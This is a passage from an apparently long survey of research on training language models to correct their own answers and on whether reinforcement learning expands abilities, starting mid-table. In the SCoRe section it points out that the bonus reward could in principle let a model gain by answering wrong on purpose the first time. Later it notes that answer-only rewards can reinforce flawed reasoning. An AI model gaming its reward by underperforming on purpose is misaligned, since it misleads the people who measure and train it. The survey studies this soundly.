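|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

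Imitation hardly raised the share of wrong answers that the model corrected. Where it helped, it was mainly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The last version of Pair-SFT made no such changes, but it also never corrected a wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give a good first answer and then repeat it with little or no change.

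Imitation also failed because the errors in the examples came from the model before training. As Pair-SFT training continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of those old answers but worse at correcting its new ones. Kumar and colleagues call this distribution shift.

The same gap appears in programming tasks. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success rate at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2 from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Testing a model on another model's mistakes can therefore overstate its ability to correct its own.

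### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it has just written, so the errors it learns to correct aren't outdated. This doesn't prevent collapse, however. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved together and the model soon stopped changing its first answer. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by learning to correct itself or by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

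SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) uses two training stages to discourage a model from improving only its first answer instead of learning to revise it. The first stage rewards a correct second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The first answers therefore stay about as flawed as before, and the model can increase its reward only by revising them.

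The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With α set to 2, the possible outcomes earn these amounts:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
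| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The total reward is highest for a wrong answer followed by a right one, so in principle a model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong. A penalty for moving too far from the original model discourages this, and the MATH results show no sign of it, since first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. On HumanEval, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems.

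On MATH, the model's second answers reached 64.4% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Most of the improvement came from the model no longer changing right answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval, revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, although the researchers had trained the model on a different set of programming problems.

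A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to give a single answer was correct on 61.8% of its first answers, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's second answers. Its accuracy fell to 59.4% when it was asked to revise. Leaving out either SCoRe's first stage or its bonus roughly halved the gain from revision, but this reduction amounts to about ten problems in a test of 500 and could be due to chance.

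Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with voting, which many earlier studies had not done. With 32 answers per problem, a vote among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 independent answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points.

SCoRe is now mainly of historical interest. It used models that didn't write long reasoning traces, and it trained them to revise only once, when asked. *S2R* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) trained models to check and correct their work within a single response. The model writes a solution, verifies it, and tries again until it judges a solution correct.

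The method starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples whose failed solutions come from the model's own answers. Examples for harder problems include more failed attempts, up to three before the correct one. Training teaches the model to write the checks on these attempts and the final solution, but ignores the failed solutions so that the model doesn't learn to make mistakes. The checks test an answer without solving the problem again. For "27 increased by twice a number is 39", the check substitutes the proposed answer, 6, into the sentence.

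With 3,111 such examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning then took it to 84.4%. This looks like a gain of 30 points from self-correction, but several of the paper's other results count against that reading:

- An equal number of reasoning traces from a stronger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, took the same base model to 80.2%.
- Two models that already had instruction tuning gained much less from the supervised stage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 48.0% to 49.6%, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 51.2% to 61.2%.
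- After the supervised stage, Qwen2.5-Math-7B repaired only 6.5% of its wrong first answers and spoiled 2.0% of its right ones. If those rates hold on MATH-500, about 82% of its first answers were already right, and revision slightly lowered the score.

Nearly all of the jump therefore came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning raised the repair rate to 13.6% and cut the spoiling rate to 1.0%, so by the same calculation, revision added about 1.5 points. This supports Kumar and colleagues' view that imitation alone isn't enough, even when the examples contain the model's own mistakes.

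The training also improved accuracy outside mathematics, but error detection didn't always improve with it. On FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 61.6% over both stages. The fully trained model recognised only 29% of its wrong solutions there, slightly fewer than before reinforcement learning.

### Four behaviours in a number game

Reinforcement learning also helps some models much more than others. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. Both began with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

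The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' answers: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Backward chaining means working back from the goal, for example by looking for a number that divides the target. Before training, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. Using a much larger Llama model didn't remove the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B also rarely backtracked.

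Qwen and Llama differ in too many ways for this comparison to show a cause, so the researchers changed Llama's behaviour directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown puzzles that used only specified behaviours, and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them before reinforcement learning. The solutions came in five versions: backtracking alone, backtracking with each of the other behaviours, and all four together. With this preparation, which the researchers call priming, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

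Three control experiments tested other explanations:

- **Empty reasoning.** Llama saw examples with no reasoning and then reached only 30% to 35%, about the same as without priming. The same treatment harmed Qwen, which stopped trying the useful behaviours.
- **Filler text.** Meaningless placeholders, as long as the real reasoning, also left Llama at 30% to 35%. Longer answers alone therefore don't explain the improvement.
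- **Wrong answers.** Llama saw reasoning with all four behaviours but only from solutions that failed. It improved as much as it did with correct solutions, so the examples didn't work by showing it how to reach right answers.

When the examples contained all four behaviours, the model backtracked and verified more as reinforcement learning went on, and used the other two less. Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing out checks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another.

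To find out whether pretraining text could supply these behaviours, the researchers used Qwen-2.5-32B to search for them in 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of web mathematics. Backtracking and verification were rare, perhaps because people who publish a solution usually leave out their failed attempts.

The researchers next sorted OpenWebMath documents into those that showed the behaviours and those that barely did. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, then continued pretraining Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After reinforcement learning, the Llama version trained on the first group performed about as well as Qwen, while the version trained on the second improved little.

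These experiments are good evidence that giving Llama the behaviours beforehand caused reinforcement learning on Countdown to work better, since neither longer text nor correct answers can explain the improvement. They don't show which behaviour matters most, because every successful set of priming examples included backtracking. Llama also made some progress without the behaviours, so the experiments don't show that they are strictly necessary.

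The experiments are weaker evidence about human text. Qwen-2.5-32B was told to include the behaviours when it rewrote the first group of documents, but not when it rewrote the second, so it may have added second thoughts that the original writers never expressed. Llama could then have learned to backtrack from Qwen, as it had earlier learned from Claude. The rewriting makes it hard to say how much ordinary web pages contributed here, but it doesn't affect the finding that base models occasionally reflect before any fine-tuning.

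### How many backtracks the examples should contain

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of backtracking in the training examples. For Countdown and Sudoku, they used a search program to produce solutions with a set number of detours, in which the reasoning takes a wrong branch, returns to the last valid decision and continues correctly. They wrote a separate procedure for the third task, Arc 1D, in which the model must find the rule that turns one row of coloured cells into another.

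They fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows final accuracy in percent. "Medium" means two backtracks for Arc 1D and Countdown and five for Sudoku, and "high" means three and ten, respectively.

| Task and model | None | One | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc 1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
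| Arc 1D, Llama 3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama 3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama 3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking. Their Countdown result is the most convincing, because one backtrack worked best for all three models and again for the newer Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one backtrack and 35.2% with none. In Sudoku, the smallest Qwen model solved nothing after training on examples with either one or ten backtracks, which looks more like failed training than a steady effect of the number of backtracks. Three tasks are also a small basis for a general rule about difficulty.

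Backtracking also made the text longer. The researchers list an average of 109 tokens for Countdown without backtracks and 796 with one, so the second version had far more tokens to use for searching. The filler experiment with Llama suggests that the extra tokens alone would not have been enough.

The Sudoku results also show that reinforcement learning can fail when a model has no initial successes. Qwen2.5-3B solved no Sudokus before training, and reinforcement learning alone left its reward at 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting. The researchers couldn't fine-tune it on its own correct solutions because it had none. Examples from the search program let it begin to learn, but this doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its starting version couldn't solve in many attempts.

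Another experiment helps to explain why wrong solutions worked as priming examples. Cai and colleagues shuffled their best backtracking examples so that each question was paired with the reasoning for a different one. Reinforcement learning then produced almost no improvement. Priming examples can be useful even if they end in the wrong answer, but their reasoning has to be about the question.

A small test on MATH problems showed the same trend as Countdown. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 25.7% after training on examples with one backtrack and 20.8% after training on examples with none. But a much stronger model had rewritten the backtracking solutions and not the others, and its clearer explanations might account for the difference.

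### A special token for backtracking

A model can also learn to signal when to backtrack and leave the backtracking itself to the harness. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added a backtracking token to the vocabulary of two small Llama models and trained them on 500,000 Countdown examples. Half were correct solutions. The rest began correctly, took a wrong step and ended with the token. The wrong step could lead away from the target, contain faulty arithmetic or use a number that wasn't available. As in *S2R*, the models were trained to react to the wrong step but not to produce it.

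When solving a puzzle, the harness samples *N* continuations. If a continuation contains the token, the harness can remove the last step and let the model try again, up to *b* times. Finally, it chooses the solution to which the model assigns the highest probability. The table shows percent accuracy on new puzzles whose targets appeared in training.

| Training and method of answering | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.2-3B |
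|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only, one answer | 28.6 | 34.0 |
| Backtracking examples, one answer | 28.9 | 27.6 |
| Backtracking examples, *N* = 32, no returns | 70.7 | 60.2 |
| Backtracking examples, *N* = 32, one return | 73.5 | 64.1 |

The training didn't help when the model gave a single answer, and it lowered the larger model's score. The improvement came almost entirely from sampling many continuations and discarding those that the model had marked as bad. Backtracking itself added only three or four points, and allowing the model to backtrack more than once added little more. The token was therefore mainly useful for judging quality. Yang and colleagues report that it replaced a separate reward model, and that using such a model to choose the best of 32 answers gave the smaller Llama only 25.6%.

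The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions this search had found. After one round, the smaller model's single answers improved by about 40 points and nearly matched the results of the full search. It had learned to avoid many dead ends that it previously needed search to escape, so better training can reduce the need for backtracking.

### When the model reasons poorly in the language

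In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could produce self-correction in Korean, in which their models reasoned much worse than in English. When instructed to correct a faulty solution, Llama 3.1-8B succeeded in 67.8% of English cases and 34.7% of Korean ones.

The researchers trained three models with reinforcement learning, then gave them back 100 of their own wrong solutions from each of two Korean mathematics tests. In a second version, they first tuned 100 neurons that matter for processing Korean, using worked corrections by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that began in English and gradually changed to Korean. The table shows how often each model corrected itself after reinforcement learning.

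| Model and test | Reinforcement learning alone | After tuning for Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, GSM8K | 4% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 29% | 68% |

Reinforcement learning alone also raised accuracy by at most 3.4 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models already had the reasoning ability but couldn't connect it to Korean input. In support of this, switching off 100 of the Korean-related neurons in Llama's early layers cut the model's success at Korean corrections from 34.7% to 8.8%. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

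The tuning examples were themselves corrections, though, so the models learned about correcting as well as about Korean. But seeing the examples evidently doesn't fully explain the self-correction, because when Kim and colleagues used the same examples with other training methods, such as continued pretraining of the whole model, the resulting models corrected themselves less on Korean MATH.

Qwen3-8B was an exception on GSM8K, where it almost never corrected itself with or without the tuning. Kim and colleagues suggest that it solves most of those problems the first time and so doesn't need to correct itself, but the test included only problems it had got wrong.

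### Training agents to recover

An agent's reward usually depends on whether the whole task succeeds, so it gives little information about which mistake mattered or whether the agent could have repaired it. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) first measured how often Qwen3-8B recovers from errors without special training, using multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v3, which tests function calls, and τ²-bench, in which the agent serves customers. GPT-5.6 Terra, which judged the records, flagged errors in 84% of runs. The agent later repaired 19% of its wrong steps, and repaired every error in only 14% of the runs that had any.

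Their method, ReflectPO, gives the agent extra practice at recovering from mistakes. The agent runs each training task eight times, and the system looks for two kinds of trouble. The first is a point where several runs with the same history take different actions, after which some succeed and others do worse. The second is a run that repeats the same actions and gets the same results. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the relevant part of the run and writes a hint. The harness restores the environment to a saved point after the questionable actions, adds the hint and lets the agent continue. The agent therefore practises from the situation its mistake created, whereas a rewind tool would return it to a point before the mistake.

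Training compares the final reward of the recovery run, *r*new, with that of the original run, *r*old. Every action after the restored point receives the credit

(*r*new − *r*old)/σ

limited to the range from −1 to 1, where σ reflects how much the value of different actions varies in the training batch. In one example, the agent had to moderate product reviews, overlooked some that were pending and scored 0.75. The hint reminded it of a pending review, and the new run scored 0.917, so training made the actions in that run more likely. If the new run had scored lower, training would have discouraged them.

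The system removes the hint before updating the model, so the agent learns to act as it did with the hint without depending on outside help in real use. Some of what the agent learns therefore comes from the stronger model's judgement about where the agent went wrong.

ReflectPO also changes how it assigns credit to the original runs. It compares the average outcome after an action with the average for all runs that reached the same point. The table shows the effects of this change and of the recovery practice separately, with scores in percent for Qwen3-8B.

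| Training | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 33.6 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 43.5 | 35.1 | 41.3 |
| Finer credit, no recovery runs | 46.9 | 32.7 | 43.2 |
| Full ReflectPO | 48.1 | 37.4 | 45.4 |

More than half of the total gain came without any recovery runs, and adding them contributed about two points. The training tasks came from a separate collection of simulated environments, so both benchmarks measure transfer to new tasks, though the training and benchmark tasks all involve calling tools. The transfer was uneven. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the larger model ended at 24.6%, about where it had started, while the smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 14.4% to 26.3%.

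Training improved recovery from errors only slightly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but barely changed the share that the agent repaired. ReflectPO raised that share by another 2.5 percentage points, but roughly four in five wrong steps still went unrepaired. It also reduced errors further, so some of its higher score probably comes from making fewer mistakes.

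## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities: comparisons by repeated sampling

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only succeed more often on problems it already solved occasionally. Accuracy on a single attempt rises in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers have the model attempt each problem many times, before and after training, and compare which problems it solves at least once.

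### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Making exactly *k* attempts and noting whether any worked gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the *c* correct ones and compute

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt.

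Suppose a model solves a problem once in 64 attempts. Its pass@1 is 1.6%, and someone who ran it once would almost certainly conclude that it can't solve the problem. Its pass@32 is 50%, because half of all possible selections of 32 attempts include the successful one. At *k* = 64 the estimate reaches 100%, but it still depends on one success. When *k* equals *n*, the total number of attempts, the formula can only return 0 or 1 for each problem, so a pass@k curve is noisiest at the largest *k*.

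Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. In an invented example, a model starts with a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it solves six of them 80% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but the original model can reach more of the problems.

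### Curves that cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They used six mathematics tests, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were ahead with few attempts, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

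The curves behaved similarly in programming and in mathematics with images, but the starting models there were already fine-tuned rather than base models. One had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write, and narrows the range of problems the model can solve. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests it had learned something new from its teacher.

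The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it during training. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved on MATH-500 and on 821 held-out competition problems from Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
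| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps of reinforcement learning more than doubled pass@1 and left pass@256 almost unchanged. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. By the end, the model could solve about 43 fewer of the 821 problems within 256 attempts than it could before training.

These figures support the claim that training adds reliability better than the claim that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Training raised the MATH-500 score by 40 points at one attempt but by only about one point at 256, so most of what it added was reliability. It did not always narrow the range. With all six reinforcement learning algorithms that the researchers compared, the trained model solved slightly more MATH-500 problems than the base model at 256 attempts, though no more than six extra.

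A simpler explanation for narrowing is that training makes a model's answers less varied, so repeated attempts produce much the same output. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This slightly improved the trained model's results at large *k*, but the base model still did better.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

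Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of guessing the right answer at least once. Models guess better than that, so a base model's results at large *k* may include many lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read solutions by hand for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six they could judge on AIME 2024.

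Even hand-checking can miss errors. One of the solutions printed as correct comes from Qwen2.5-7B, on a problem that asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model gets a negative number of residents, writes that there must be an error and starts again. Its second try ends in the equation 900 = 1924, so it switches to a different approach, which gives the right answer, 73. This is clear backtracking by a base model, but the final calculation contains two mistakes. The model adds the four ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the errors cancel.

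In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. The formula is the same, except that *c* is now the number of attempts that meet both conditions. If four of a model's 64 attempts reach the right answer but only one of the four does so by sound reasoning, its pass@16 is 69% and its CoT-Pass@16 is 25%.

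One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had a small reasoning model check each solution several times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in earlier comparisons. When the reasoning also had to pass the check, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and another competition set, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

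Lucky answers therefore explain some of the crossing curves but probably not all, because Yue and colleagues' curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. The automatic checker also introduces a bias. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps could fail the check even when its method is sound.

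They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than unsound reasoning, sound solutions earn above-average rewards and training makes them more common. The argument fails when a model has a faulty shortcut that happens to give the right answer. In their own training run, many right answers to the easier training questions still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps, though the model appeared from its scores to have mastered most of those questions.

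### Longer training and earlier training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they studied were trained too briefly or too narrowly. Wen and colleagues describe two projects from 2025 that trained for longer or on more varied problems. *ProRL* reported reasoning patterns that the base model had not shown, and suggested that earlier experiments stayed within one subject and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. But it acknowledged some loss in pass@k. *AceReason-Nemotron* reported statistically significant gains at up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting lead on recent programming problems, whose solutions are hard to guess.

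These results conflict with the table above, in which more training lowered pass@256. Yue and colleagues used only 2,000 training problems, all in mathematics, and a model that sees the same problems repeatedly may specialise in them. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of more training steps from the effect of more varied problems.

The effects of reinforcement learning may also depend on the training that came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints during training. They trained copies of each checkpoint by reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, or supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

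Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. After only four billion tokens of pretraining, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues infer that this drop comes from the usual order of training, in which fine-tuning precedes reinforcement learning. They reason that once a model has been trained on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning has less to add and mostly refines what the model can already do.

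This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, and the curves still crossed. The results may also differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while many of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed only after more attempts than that. Another possible reason is that a weak checkpoint has more to gain. A third is that Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained text written by instruction-trained models, so its "base" versions may behave as if they had been partly fine-tuned.

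The figures for the earliest checkpoints leave out runs that failed to improve at all. On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning until the researchers added ten billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining. A model four times as large scored higher but did not gain more from reinforcement learning.

Nor do the checkpoints show what ordinary human writing can teach. Their pretraining text came from OLMo-2's mid-training mix, with its largely synthetic mathematics.

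### Planning, execution and verification

A count of solved problems doesn't show which ability improved. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) divide mathematical problem solving into planning the steps, executing them correctly and verifying the result. They trained Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH problems and sampled 64 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, at several temperatures.

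GPT-4.1 mini graded planning by listing the essential steps of the reference solution and checking whether the model's solution included them all. The execution grade was the share of solutions with all these steps that had no mathematical or logical error that made the answer wrong. Even the smallest model included the right steps for most problems. Execution depended much more on model size than planning did. Reinforcement learning improved execution in all three models and changed planning less.

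Reinforcement learning reduced basic mistakes in arithmetic and logic but not mistakes about high-school mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success on one problem depended heavily on whether it happened to write "unit" or "block", a choice that made no difference to the mathematics.

Reinforcement learning produced the largest gains on problems of medium difficulty but hardly helped the model solve problems it had never solved before. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved two such problems among the training problems the researchers examined and none among the test problems. Qin and colleagues call this limit a "coverage wall" and attribute it to weak planning.

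However, the planning grade gives credit for steps found in a finished solution, so even a model that chose each step as it went would count as having planned. MATH-500 problems also usually need only three or four steps and have one standard approach, which leaves little planning to improve. The result may not apply to an agent that must choose among dozens of possible actions.

The researchers defined verification but didn't measure it, because small models rarely correct themselves. Their finding that the gains are mostly in execution is therefore based on a comparison of only two of the three abilities. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning improves self-correction or backtracking.

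### Agents that need a second search

Repeated attempts can't supply information that an agent has to look up. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first search for the film to learn who directed it, then search for the director. An agent allowed only one search per attempt can't do this however many attempts it gets, unless it already has part of the answer.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each may use up to *T* rounds of search. It is estimated in the same way as pass@k, separately for each value of *T*.

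They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained two versions on the same 200 HotpotQA questions. One learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the exact right answer. The other imitated one model run per question, which the researchers built from HotpotQA's notes on where the evidence is. Each agent searched a collection of ten paragraphs per question and made 64 attempts. These are the results, in percent, on 100 new questions that need two dependent searches, with up to five rounds allowed:

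| Attempts | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 54.1 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 64.1 | 69.0 |
| 64 | 77.0 | 73.0 | 81.0 |

The curves cross in the opposite direction from those of Yue and colleagues. Reinforcement learning made the agent slightly worse with one attempt but better with 64. The agent answered five questions that the starting model never answered and missed one that the starting model got. Compared with the fine-tuned version, it gained nine questions and lost one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do.

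The counts are too small to support this firmly. If training had no real effect, each question that changed sides would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would happen about 22% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would happen about 2% of the time, so the advantage over supervised fine-tuning is less likely to be chance. By the same test, Yue and colleagues' AIME list is weak evidence by itself. The base model solved four problems that the trained model didn't, with none the other way, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. Their case depends on the same pattern recurring across many models and tests.

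Other results from the agent study also suggest that luck can change a score by a few questions. After 850 training steps the agent answered 78 of the 100 questions, one more than the starting model, and after 1,000 steps it answered 81. The final agent answered 80 when allowed two searches, 78 when allowed three and 81 when allowed five.

Zhai and colleagues also tested questions that compare two things and need two independent searches. Reinforcement learning again gained five questions and lost one. Across both kinds of question, it gained 10 and lost 2, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. But comparison questions are easy to guess, because many have only two plausible answers. The fine-tuned agent got 67% of them right within 64 attempts without searching.

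The 9 to 1 result also needs careful reading. Both versions trained on the same questions, but supervised fine-tuning used one rigid example of each, while reinforcement learning ran for 1,000 steps with 16 attempts per step. The fine-tuned agent averaged 15 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. More attempts help little when an agent keeps repeating the same searches. More varied examples might have prevented this repetition, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per problem beat reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 attempts.

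The study can't show what pretraining alone provides, because the starting model was already instruction-tuned. The researchers say that reinforcement learning shifted the agent towards strategies it already had, which is closer to Yue and colleagues' explanation than the study's conclusion suggests. On the five newly answered questions, the starting model usually found the first paragraph but failed to use it to write a useful second search. The trained agent copied the right name from the first result and searched for that. Whether this is a new ability or a more reliable combination of old ones depends on how "ability" is defined.

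### Later agent studies and recovery from errors

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) makes a broader comparison, using four tests that cover programming, function calls, database queries and FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. The trained agents kept outperforming their starting models as the number of attempts grew. This makes Zhai and colleagues' result more credible, although the detailed experiments used Qwen3-4B, another small model that its developer had already fine-tuned.

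The trained agents were well ahead when they had many turns, but with few turns their lead shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both versions of the model in the same situations, sampled 16 actions from each and compared their quality. They measured quality by calculating the exact value of each move in FrozenLake and by the share of tests passed in programming.

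| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model acts better, all situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model acts better, just after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Task completed after an error, starting model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Task completed after an error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model recovered from errors better than the starting model, but its ordinary moves were no better and perhaps slightly worse. This is the most direct evidence in these comparisons that reinforcement learning improves recovery, and it explains why the agent needs spare turns to show its advantage. But the researchers inserted the errors, and agents may recover less well from mistakes that follow from their own beliefs.

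An agent that gets better at recovering from errors but no better at individual steps gains little when steps can't be undone. An agent that sends payments, for example, would benefit more from making fewer errors.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training taught the model to assemble long successful runs from actions it already assigned a reasonable probability. On Terminal-Bench, the starting model assigned the trained model's individual actions nearly as high a probability as its own, but it assigned the trained model's complete runs a far lower probability than the trained model did. The second finding is weak support because any model whose behaviour has changed will, on average, assign its own output a higher probability than its earlier version does. The starting model might also complete the same task with different output.

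By contrast, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that a supervised fine-tuned agent's pass@8 on Terminal-Bench fell from 46.1% to 39.3% in 20 steps of reinforcement learning, while the score of a version with additional mid-training held steady. The fall amounts to six tasks out of 89 in a single run.

### What failed attempts cannot prove

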